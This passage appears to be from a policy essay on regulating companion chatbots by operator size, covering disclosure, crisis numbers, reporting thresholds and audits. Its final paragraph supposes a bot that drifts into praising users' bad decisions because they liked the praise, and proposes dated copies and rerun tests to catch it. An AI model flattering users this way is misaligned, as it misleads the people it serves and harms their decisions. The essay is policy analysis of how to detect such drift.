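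It makes more sense to give lone operators fewer duties than to exempt them entirely. Any operator can disclose that a bot is a bot at almost no cost. Any bot that builds relationships with the public should be able to give out a crisis number, and its operator should have to act on harm they know about. Annual reports and clinical expertise are different because they cost almost as much for a small audience as for a large one. The same is true of the independent audits that California ordered in September 2026, which Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) describes as a duty of chatbot developers.

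Limiting those duties to chatbots above a certain number of users would lose little information. If one user in 10,000 expresses suicidal thoughts in a given month, a bot with 50 users would receive one such message about every 17 years on average, so a health department would learn nothing from its annual reports. A platform with 20 million users would receive about 2,000 a month. The small bot would still need to respond properly to that one message, but it wouldn't need a reporting system.

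If legislators set a threshold based on income, it would miss popular free bots, and one based on registered accounts would miss bots on Bluesky, whose users never register with the operator. Counting the people who exchanged messages with the bot in the past month would work better. But one viral post could then change a hobbyist's duties overnight, so the law would need to give operators some time to comply.

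Varying duties by size would not prevent drift. A bot might comply on the day it opens and, six months later, praise its users' bad decisions because they liked being praised. The existing duties to have a protocol and display a notice don't require the operator to check for this. A rule could require anyone who trains a companion bot on its users' reactions, or lets it rewrite its own personality file, to keep dated copies and rerun a fixed set of test questions after each change. The operator of a small bot could do that in an evening, and after an incident would have the kind of file history that was missing in MJ Rathbun's case.
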